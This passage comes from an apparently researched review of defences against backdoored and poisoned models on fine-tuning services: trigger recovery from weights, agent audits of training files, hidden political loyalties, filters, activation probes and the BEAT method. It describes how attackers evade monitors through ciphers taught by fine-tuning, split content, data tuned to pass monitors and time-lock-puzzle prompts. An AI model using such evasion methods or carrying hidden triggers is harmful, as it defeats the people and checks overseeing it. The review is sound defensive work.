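Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token across the clean models. The method computes z for several early layers and reports the token with the highest value.

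The procedure worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors, each time identifying one of the trigger phrase's tokens out of about 50,000. The 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, so the result covers less variety than 14 separate phrases would. But Khilar had settled on the procedure before the final tests, and it worked on two differently built models. It recovered 0 of 16 triggers when the attacker had prepared for the method.

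The method suits a fine-tuning provider well because the provider has the original model and can easily make a few clean fine-tunes, and the test doesn't require guessing what the backdoor does. The main doubt is whether it would work on large models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose accuracy fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

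### How realistic the test backdoors are

Researchers planted the backdoors in all of these tests, and none came from a real attack.

| Study | What the tester needs | Model size (parameters) | Share of training examples with the backdoor | What the backdoor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | 270 million to 14 billion | 50% | Repeats a hostile sentence or writes insecure code |
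| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights and a clean model | 7 to 9 billion | About 5% in their own models | Quotes a villain, for example |
| Hughes and colleagues | Weights and knowledge of the bad behaviour | 1 to 70 billion | 1% to 10% | Stops refusing, for example |
| Hasan and Hossain | Replies and a way to recognise bad ones | 3 to 15 billion | 80% | Prints the name of a type of attack |
| Khilar | Weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tunes | Under 0.5 billion | 12.5% | Agrees with the user's wrong answers |

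The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, but Tinker customers can fine-tune one with a trillion. Larger models may learn triggers more precisely or memorise their examples differently, and these experiments can't show whether they do.

In their post, Hughes and colleagues call their own test backdoors unrealistic, partly because cheap fine-tuning damages a model in ways that its developer would notice before release. This is a fair criticism if the concern is sabotage inside an AI company, but it applies less to a fine-tuning service, where customers do cheap fine-tuning on small files. The fixed hostile sentence is more of a problem, because a real customer has no reason to want it, and so are the very high shares of poisoned data, which may make the trigger easier to extract.

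Ordinary tests would also reveal some of the damage. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoored Gemma 3 12B complied with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so plain challenge prompts would have caught it. A backdoored OLMo 3 7B would probably have passed, since it complied with 1% of harmful requests without the trigger and 64% with it.

### Does a provider need the exact trigger?

Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is hard to recover triggers consistently but easy to tell that something is "weird" about the models. That might be enough for a provider deciding whether to release a model. If hundreds of random strings unlock it, the provider should block the model whether or not one of them is a planted trigger.

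Vague signs of trouble don't show what caused it. The cause may be harmless data from an honest customer, who needs advice rather than a closed account. TruthfulQA scores are also an unreliable sign. Many of the *ToxScreen* backdoors shifted them, by up to 10 percentage points, but the GPT-4o model trained on poisonous recipes scored the same as before. Hughes and colleagues also measured the shift against matching models trained without the poisoned examples. A provider can't train those models until it knows which examples are poisoned.

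A detector that gives only a verdict would also raise more false alarms than correct ones if few models had backdoors. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 models have a backdoor, and a detector flags 88% of those and 5% of the clean ones. It would flag 880 backdoored models and 4,950 clean ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

A candidate trigger is much more useful because the provider can test it by sending new harmful requests, with and without the string, to both the original and the fine-tuned model. If only the fine-tuned model complies, and only when the string is present, fine-tuning created a conditional weakness. The string may be a jailbreak rather than the planted trigger, but the provider still has direct evidence that the model is unsafe and can show it to the customer.

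A recovered string doesn't have to match the planted trigger to expose a compromised model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a partial trigger is often enough. Khilar suggests that training a model on one trigger probably makes close variants work too, so there may be no single correct string to recover. Khilar calls the method's output a "trigger-equivalent" token.

The exact trigger matters more once the provider starts to investigate. The provider could search past conversations for the trigger to see whether anyone had used it, and tell a customer with poisoned data which supplier's examples contained it. A different string that also activates the backdoor, like the odd string that set off one of the insecure-code models, would not help with either task. Part of the real trigger usually would help, because a provider that still has the training file can search the file for the recovered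 word and read the rest of the phrase.

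## Auditing the training data together with the model

A provider that holds the bookshop's training file can find the word "heron" by reading the file instead of guessing. A reader will notice that a few replies are in French, see what their prompts have in common, and ask the finished model about a heron. The same approach could have caught the GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on poisonous seafood recipes, because anyone who had read the recipes would have known to mention fish in the test prompts.

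Auditing the training data together with the model is the strongest reply to the argument that tests can't cover every trigger. It works only if the auditor recognises the relevant examples, and a large service can't pay people to read every file.

### How the auditing agent works

Egler and colleagues gave the reading to an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools and decide for itself what to do next. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with no extra training. It receives the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and an audit with all the tools typically goes like this:

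1. The agent reads examples from the file one at a time. It can also request a summary, for which a cheaper model reads the file in blocks of 100 examples and copies out anything suspicious word for word.
2. It forms a hypothesis about what the examples teach, such as that a certain phrase switches off the model's refusals.
3. It sends the same prompt to the original and fine-tuned models and compares the replies.
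4. It runs an elicited test, which adds the suspected trigger or format to each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests. If the model answers in code, the agent can write a program to decode the replies before the judge sees them.
5. It writes a report and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The agent can repeat these steps or change their order. An audit using only the file and the two models took about 24 turns and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average. Egler and colleagues kept the instructions general to avoid favouring particular attacks. They chose Sonnet over the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material. A provider using its own model could presumably lift such safeguards for the auditor.

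The comparison in the third step assumes that the original model is safe. If the customer started from a model they had fine-tuned earlier, the provider should compare the result with the model from before the first fine-tuning job and read the files from every job.

### What an elicited test adds

In one audit, the customer's training file contained ten examples with the same unusual system message. The fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to 10% of the test requests under an ordinary system message and 84% under the unusual one. The original model gave no harmful replies under the unusual message. For another malicious model, the rates were 0.67% and 31.33%, so a provider that tested only with an ordinary message would probably have released it.

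Including the trigger in a test prompt makes that prompt much more likely to expose the backdoor. If the model fails on 31% of prompts that contain the trigger, ten such prompts have about a 98% chance of exposing the backdoor. Most of the difficulty is in finding the trigger in the training file.

One of the malicious files had ten bad examples among 1,000. An agent that reads 20 examples at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of them. The agent rarely caught this attack until Egler and colleagues gave it the summarising tool, which covers the whole file.

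The agent also handled files whose harmful examples were encoded. It worked out the encoding from a few examples and used it to write a harmful request. The original model couldn't decode the request, but the fine-tuned model answered it.

### How much the agent detected

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. Eight were malicious and reproduced attacks from earlier research. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of their training files. In the file with ten bad examples, it missed all ten and flagged some of the harmless ones, including a passage about the nature of death.

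The other five models were harmless. Their training data consisted of two general instruction datasets, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

For each combination of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, giving 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones. The researchers counted any score at or above a chosen threshold as an alarm. A 1% false positive rate means one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random audit of a malicious model scores higher than a random audit of a harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

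| Tools | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard HEx-PHI test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Querying both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Reading the file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| File and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| File, queries, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| File, queries, elicited test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
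| File, queries, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| File, queries, elicited test, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and running Python code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Querying the models without the file was almost useless, because the agent didn't know what to ask. When the agent read the file without using either model, it detected slightly more than the standard test did. With every tool, it detected 90 of the 160 malicious audits (56.2%) at a 1% false positive rate and caught each of the eight attacks at least once, but Egler and colleagues say attackers could frequently evade it.

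The agent gave some of its highest scores to a model with a planted trigger string. Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude's own training data included descriptions of this kind of backdoor. A less famous attack might therefore be harder for the agent to recognise.

The agent did worst on a model fine-tuned on lists of numbers from a misaligned model, a method known as subliminal learning. In one audit, this model failed 4.33% of the test requests and the original model failed 5.33%, so neither the training file nor the test gave the agent much evidence. When the agent did flag the model, it had often mistaken the wording of the prompts for a jailbreak.

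### Why more tools did not always help

Extra tools also helped the agent find faults in the harmless models. The model trained on Alpaca answered a harmful request written in a simple code, which the original model had decoded and refused. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse, though its answers weren't very useful. The agent also gave high scores to the model trained on proteins and disease because it judged that the data contained false medical information.

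Some of these alarms counted as false only because Egler and colleagues labelled the models by the customer's intent but asked the agent about the model's safety. A provider would want to know that fine-tuning on Alpaca had weakened a model's refusals, even though that is no reason to close the customer's account. The agent's single risk score can't separate whether the model is safe from whether the account should be closed. Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak a harmless model.

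The last two rows of the table have the same AUROC, yet at a 1% false positive rate one combination detected 4.2% and the other 56.2%. It seems unlikely that running Python code made so much difference. With all the tools, a threshold of 9 produced one false alarm. Without Python, a few more harmless audits probably scored 9, which would have forced the threshold up to 10, a score that very few malicious models received.

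The 56.2% is also the best of nine results, so it probably overstates the method's performance. The combination of file, queries and elicited test looks safer, since it had the highest AUROC and detected 45.3% with no false alarms.

Repeating the audit also helped. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of the same model with only the file and queries, then had another agent read the transcripts, investigate further and give the final score. This raised the detection rate at zero false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%. The whole procedure probably costs a little over $10 per model, less than a tenth of the average price of the fine-tuning.

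### What five harmless models can show

If the 100 harmless audits were independent, one false alarm would mean the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4.7%, at 95% confidence. But the audits cover only five models, so they aren't independent. Even if an auditor raised no alarms on five randomly chosen customers' models, it could still raise one on up to 45% of the rest, at the same confidence level.

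Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases, such as the insecure code, among the five datasets, so the agent might do better on ordinary customers' files. But five datasets leave out nearly everything customers do with fine-tuning, including legal work, medical notes and fiction with violent characters. Because most customers are presumably honest, a provider would need to test the agent on hundreds of real jobs before letting it block anyone.

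The agent's skill may also have changed since 2025. When Egler and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's o3 and kept the same two tools, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 20.3% to 16.6%, so the result depends on which model does the auditing. Newer models are more capable, but they could also help an attacker write a training file that is harder to detect.

### Auditing for a narrow hidden loyalty

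Research on models that secretly favour someone shows the same contrast between testing a model and reading its data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician when a conversation met a certain condition and to behave normally otherwise. For three versions, they mixed the poisoned examples with enough ordinary conversations to reduce their share of the data to 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%. The hidden behaviour still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations designed to activate it.

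Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box techniques with fixed prompts, such as asking the model about its loyalties or writing the start of its reply for it. They collected 30 replies for each technique and model. None revealed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew the condition. When the auditor knew the politician, the best technique worked in 17% of replies from one of the undiluted models, but in at most 3.3% (one in 30) from the diluted ones.

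Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, did little better. The behaviour appeared in three of its 300 conversations with the diluted models. In all three, Petri had been told both the politician and the condition, so an accurate description of a trigger may not be enough to activate it. An auditor with the training file could copy the wording and structure of real examples.

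Lamerton and Roger audited the data by having a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern.

| Bad examples in the data | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A sample from the first mixture should contain about 12 bad examples, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40% of them. A provider that read the whole file instead of 100 conversations would be very unlikely to miss every bad example.

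Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. But two ordinary conversations also received the top rating in each sample, so a clean file of similar conversations would probably have started an investigation too. The monitor is better suited to finding suspicious examples for an elicited test, which can then show whether the model learned anything harmful from them.

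### Predicting a model's behaviour from its data

Rejecting a bad file before training would take even fewer resources. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with a benchmark of over 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery.

Seventeen leading models did badly when they only read 100 examples and gave a probability, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right about half the time, which is roughly what guessing would achieve on a test set where half the answers were yes. A stronger model therefore isn't automatically a better judge of training data.

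Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the task. An agent searches the dataset and reports any patterns that could corrupt a model. Another model reads the report and scores how strongly the data pushes towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines four numbers:

log-odds of misbehaviour = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

Here α is how often this kind of misbehaviour followed fine-tuning in the past, γ is the data's score for it, B is the data's highest score for any kind of misbehaviour, and b is how often the model misbehaved this way before fine-tuning. The weights w come from earlier fine-tuning runs on weaker models. This method reached an AUROC of 0.801 on stronger models and new datasets. It relies heavily on B, which suggests that a high score for one kind of misbehaviour is a warning sign for the others.

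The scores also helped a classifier find bad examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. When the team used the scores to clean a real conversation dataset, models trained on the cleaned data gave fewer bad answers to multiple-choice questions. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

The team measured misbehaviour with fixed questions, which would miss a hidden trigger. This is the main weakness for a provider worried about backdoors. The forecasts are more useful for catching a general change in behaviour, and a provider would still need to test the trained model.

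### Harmless examples and data written to pass

A training file can cause misalignment even when nothing in it is wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on advice that was good in its own setting, such as telling scientists to share their research data. The models then gave similar advice about app users' personal data. The rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% before fine-tuning to between 11.9% and 31.2% after it. Fine-tuning on examples from animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal, raised the rate on questions about fairness between men and women from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%.

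General tests barely detected the change. On eight open-ended questions that researchers use to look for broad misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples to the training data didn't reliably help with privacy either. Fifty good examples about users' privacy brought the rate back to its level before fine-tuning, but to add them, a provider must first know that privacy is the problem.

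These were artificial datasets of about 1,000 examples that all taught one behaviour, and the test questions closely resembled the training prompts. Rewording the questions weakened the effect without removing it. Bakman and colleagues also found the effect with Dolly, a real instruction dataset. Training on 391 examples selected from Dolly made models less fair to social groups than training on 391 random ones.

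Bakman and colleagues conclude that a model's alignment is difficult to predict from its training data alone. That seems right for data like theirs, where each example is good advice. An auditor could still use the training data to choose better tests by looking for situations where the learned behaviour would be wrong. Bakman and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write questions about such situations to match the Dolly examples, so an auditing agent could probably do the same.

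A determined attacker can also design training data to get past whatever inspects it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that an AI system with enough practice against a data monitor could write training data that passed it and still misaligned a small research model. A data monitor's approval is therefore weaker evidence when the customer has had many chances to learn what it accepts. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract their auditing agent, but they expect future attackers to use data that distracts it or that it can't understand.

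These are good reasons to check the model as well as the training file. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across the stages of fine-tuning, where defences built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

### Auditing without the data

Outside auditors often cannot read the training file. A company that rents a fine-tuned model from another firm may only be able to send prompts to the model, like Lamerton and Roger's black-box auditors.

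An auditor who has the weights but not the training file can still learn some of what the file would have shown. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can use these biases to identify the subject. If the traces pointed to seafood, the auditor would know to mention fish in the test prompts. Like the activation comparisons of Haselhorst and colleagues, this method would help little if the trigger were a random string, and a file that mixed many subjects would presumably leave fainter traces.

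Conversely, some auditors may have the training data but not the model. Chen and colleagues suggest using their forecasts in outside audits of AI companies' training, and in cases where developers publish their training data but keep the weights private, as some have proposed. Outsiders could then read the data for possible triggers, but they could run an elicited test only if the developer also let them send prompts to the model.

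## Safety filters on prompts and replies, and customers who adapt to them

A backdoor that survives every test before release does no harm until the model writes a harmful reply. A filter that recognises the reply as harmful can block it even if nobody has found the trigger.

### How a filter decides

A filter is a classifier, usually much smaller than the model it guards. It scores the prompt, the reply or both, and the provider acts if the score is above a threshold. OpenAI's free moderation tool for developers, for example, scores each prompt and reply from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and illicit advice. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block, and warns that the tool may flag a refusal that discusses harmful content. If a developer shows users the reply as the model writes it, the tool's scores arrive only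 after the reply is complete, so a filter meant to block such a reply has to score it while the model is still writing.

Lowering a filter's blocking threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless exchanges, which make up nearly all of the traffic. If 100 of the ten million exchanges a service handles each day are attacks, a filter with a 1% false positive rate blocks about 100,000 harmless exchanges to stop at most 100 attacks.

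Google DeepMind's researchers built this imbalance into their choice of threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold that minimised

Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where each e is an error rate on one set of prompts and each w is its weight. The weight was 50 for ordinary prompts wrongly flagged, 5 for attacks missed, and 2 for harmless questions about cybersecurity wrongly flagged. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

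### Why a filter does not need the trigger

The bookshop's model should answer only in English. A filter that checks the language of each reply would catch the French answer about the grey heron, even though nobody who set it up had thought of herons. A tester may never try a rare trigger, but anyone who exploits the backdoor has to use it, and the resulting reply passes through the filter every time.

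This solves only part of the problem, because the provider still has to decide in advance what to look for. A filter that reads only prompts benefits less, because it usually cannot recognize a trigger string, although the accompanying request may be openly harmful.

### What an adaptive attacker can exploit

An adaptive attacker knows, or can work out, how a filter operates and changes their behaviour to get past it. They can use content the filter can't read, split harmful content into pieces that are each harmless alone, or use content whose harm depends on facts the filter doesn't have.

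Encoded text is the obvious example of unreadable content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got past the company's older filters by splitting up or disguising harmful content. However, disguising content can make a model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but only 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. Cunningham and colleagues are not reassured, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

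*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) showed that single-sample filters, which check each example or exchange on its own, are limited in principle because individually harmless exchanges can together convey forbidden information. To close this gap, a provider has to examine many exchanges together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and OpenAI says it improved its safeguards' handling of context across conversations for GPT-6.2 Astra.

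A filter can interpret every word of a request correctly and still lack the facts needed to judge it. A request to find a program's weak points is routine when it comes from the program's owner but may be the start of a break-in when it comes from someone else, even if the wording is identical. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

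Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by blocking almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In August it retrained the filter on rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, which cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and plans to give professional researchers access by a separate route. That seems the right approach, because a conversation alone can't establish who the user is.

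### Why fine-tuning makes filtering harder

An ordinary user who wants a model to reply in a secret code normally has to explain the code in the prompt, where a filter can read it. A fine-tuning customer can teach the code through the training file instead, so the explanation appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. Models usually perform worse when they work with disguised text, but the practice they get during fine-tuning may reduce this loss.

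This weakens one of the better defences, which is to filter the prompt and reply together. Anthropic's newer filters do this because a disguised reply often makes sense only alongside the prompt that asked for it. For a fine-tuned model, the filter may also need the training file. A provider could supply the file or the findings of an audit of it.

The provider can't simply block everything the filter doesn't understand, because honest customers also teach models unusual formats, such as protein sequences or a company's internal abbreviations.

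### CIFR and activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of its text. To answer an encoded question, the model has to decode it, so the question's meaning may be detectable in the activations even when it can't be read from the text.

Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested this idea with the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR). They fine-tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 70B on harmless datasets (general questions, proteins and answers from a stronger model) and others on harmful material in seven encodings. Without the harmless models, a monitor that flagged every prompt would get a perfect score. The team also sent the harmless models openly harmful requests, which an honest customer's model may receive too.

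The probe calculates

P(harmful) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations for the last token at layer 32, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Youstra and colleagues trained one probe on activations from eight fine-tuned models, four harmless and four harmful, then tested it on new prompts. Three of the seven encodings were absent from its training, including one from what the researchers counted as a new family.

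| Monitor | Detection on the four encodings in the probe's training | Detection on the three new encodings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0% to 0.2% |
| A separate Claude model | 45.8% to 100% | 80.7% to 100% |
| The fine-tuned model judging its own input | 87.4% to 99.9% | 88.5% to 99.7% |
| Activation probe | 100% | 96.8% to 99.5% |

The probe averaged 99.4% over the seven encodings, which supports the team's headline figure of over 99%, although its rate for one new encoding was lower. The two language-model monitors missed many encoded messages despite instructions to watch for them. Letting the fine-tuned model judge its own input is also risky because a malicious customer could train it to give the wrong verdict.

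A probe trained only on plainly worded harm did noticeably worse on new encodings than probes trained on more varied data, and adding a single family of encodings to the training data produced most of the improvement. This suggests that the probe learned something about harm that doesn't depend on a particular code. But the "new" family also worked by simple substitution, like some of the encodings in the training data, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the probe would work on a very different one.

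Youstra and colleagues also found that many different directions in the activations indicate harm. After fitting one probe, they removed the direction it used from the activations and fitted another, repeating this 500 times. The first 100 directions each separated harmful from harmless inputs almost perfectly, and later ones did better than chance up to about the 300th. A provider could therefore use several probes that use different directions, which might make it harder for customers to evade all of them at once.

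The probe was also at least 99.6% accurate on the harmless models in each dataset. That may still not be enough for a service that handles millions of harmless exchanges a day.

The benchmark has a more serious gap, which the team acknowledges. It didn't test the probe against anyone trying to evade it, or against the kind of attack Davies and colleagues describe. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that further training can teach models to evade some monitors that read activations. Fine-tuning customers influence that training, though they would find it harder to train against the probe if they couldn't see its scores.

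### BEAT: testing what a prompt does to refusals

A filter can also measure how a prompt affects the model, regardless of what the prompt means. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes BEAT, a method that does this with only black-box access. It relies on the fact that a trigger that switches off refusals will often do so for any harmful request in the same prompt.

The method works as follows:

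1. The defender chooses a harmful test request p that the model refuses consistently.
2. The defender samples ten replies to p and keeps the first ten words of each, since a refusal usually begins at once.
3. When a user's prompt x arrives, the defender appends it to p and samples ten more replies.
4. A language model turns each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the defender measures the distance D between the two sets of replies.

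The defender flags x if

D(replies to p, replies to p + x) > ε

where ε is a chosen threshold. D is the earth mover's distance, which is the least total change needed to turn one set of replies into the other. If x is an ordinary question, the model still refuses p and D is small. If x contains the trigger, the model starts to comply with p and D is large.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on three models they had fine-tuned with backdoors, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and five models that other researchers had backdoored. BEAT caught every triggered prompt at a 5% false positive rate. On the models the team had fine-tuned, three older methods caught an average of between 26% and 49% of triggered prompts. These methods look for odd words or check whether deleting or rewording part of the prompt changes the reply, so they depend more on the form of the trigger than BEAT does.

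A 5% false positive rate would be too high for a filter that blocks prompts. The true rate might be much lower, because BEAT separated prompts with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly. But each test used 200 prompts without a trigger, and even no false alarms among 200 prompts would not rule out a rate of 1.5% at 95% confidence. Checking a prompt also took 0.88 seconds on average, so a provider might use BEAT only for suspicious models or accounts.

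The team tried to defeat BEAT in a few ways. Reducing the number of poisoned examples from 50 to 10 left the AUROC above 99%. A trigger based on sentence structure lowered it to 93.7%, presumably because joining two requests changes the structure. Using three test requests raised it to 96.5%. These checks are useful but fall well short of a determined search for attacks that BEAT would miss.

BEAT would not detect the bookshop's heron, because French replies have nothing to do with refusals. It could also miss a backdoor that unlocks only advice on fraud, since the model might still refuse a test request about hacking, or a trigger that requires several turns, since it might not work inside a single combined prompt. For the backdoors BEAT does suit, however, a customer worried about poisoned data can run it without the provider's help.

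### How the laboratories' own filters perform

The best measurements of filters in real use come from AI companies. Anthropic trained the first version of its filter mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

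Cunningham and colleagues compared four later designs. They paid people to look for attacks and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
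|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and reply (older design) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a filter for suspicious exchanges | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the last design, a probe scores every exchange as the model writes and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier, a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of their scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Combining them works well partly because they make different mistakes.

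The probe needs little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. To stop one odd word from blocking a whole reply, they train the probe on its average score over 16 consecutive tokens. The training also concentrates on the places where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe doesn't learn to flag a harmless opening just because some dangerous replies start the same way.

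The savings in computing are clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. If the newest design had been no better than the older one, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the trials. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two designs, but outside experts found such attacks on the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

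Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their results informed the probes Google has since deployed. The simplest probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a short harmful request barely changes the average. Using the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, along with other changes, reduced the miss rate to 3%. The revised probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions.

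Companies have also accepted more false alarms for their newest models. OpenAI added activation classifiers that can stop GPT-5.6 mid-reply. It says the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. The safeguards also block some harmless requests, so OpenAI lets users retry them on a less capable model.

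Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon found a way past the filters soon after launch. Anthropic says the method produced only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It says a retrained filter now stops the method in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that requests are blocked more often than with Claude Opus 5.

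None of these evaluations tested filters on models that customers had fine-tuned. They also cover only a few severe dangers, so they provide little evidence about how well filters would catch fraud or a shopping assistant that secretly favours one brand. The CIFR results are encouraging because they show that one probe can work across many fine-tuned versions of the same model, but a provider would need to repeat the measurement for its own models and customers.

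### A proof that some models cannot be filtered

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that there are models for which no efficient filter works. Their main theorem concerns filters on prompts and makes these assumptions:

- The model is untrusted, and some prompts make it produce harmful replies.
- The filter's designer can query the model, but the filter can't read the weights or activations when it judges a prompt.
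- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter has to accept most prompts from a harmless source that can produce a very large number of different ones.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, and the solution is

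r^(2^t) mod n

where r is a random number and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. As far as anyone knows, someone without the primes has to square r repeatedly, t times in a row, and extra computers don't help. The maker can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the primes.

For example, take the primes 7 and 11, so that n = 77, with r = 2 and t = 10. Solving the puzzle directly takes ten squarings. The maker can instead divide 2^10 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, take the remainder, 4, and compute the answer as 2^4 = 16. With large primes and a large t, the maker finishes quickly while everyone else has to wait.

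The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the result in the random choices used to write an ordinary-looking prompt. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. The proof sets t so that the model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't reliably tell this prompt from a harmless one.

In two further results from Ball and colleagues, the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key, which defeats any filter that runs in a realistic time, even one more powerful than the model. They concede that such cooperation may be uncommon today, but a fine-tuning service is unusually well suited to it, since a malicious customer has helped to train the model. However, as with the digital-signature backdoor, a model might not be able to learn the necessary cryptography from examples. Youstra and colleagues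 dropped two stronger ciphers because the fine-tuned model couldn't produce harmful replies in them, although they expect future models to learn more sophisticated ones.

The theorem on replies shows that, for every model, there could be another model and a definition of harm such that the second model's replies are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This is true even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof assumes that harm depends on something neither the model nor the filter can check, such as the effects of a business plan, which become clear only after someone carries it out. Ball and colleagues point out that filtering replies is easy when the harm is easy to recognise, so their theorem does not apply to filters that look for openly dangerous instructions.

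The problem remains even if the filter can rewrite prompts instead of just rejecting them. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for this case, provided the hidden message can survive the filter's edits as a good watermark would.

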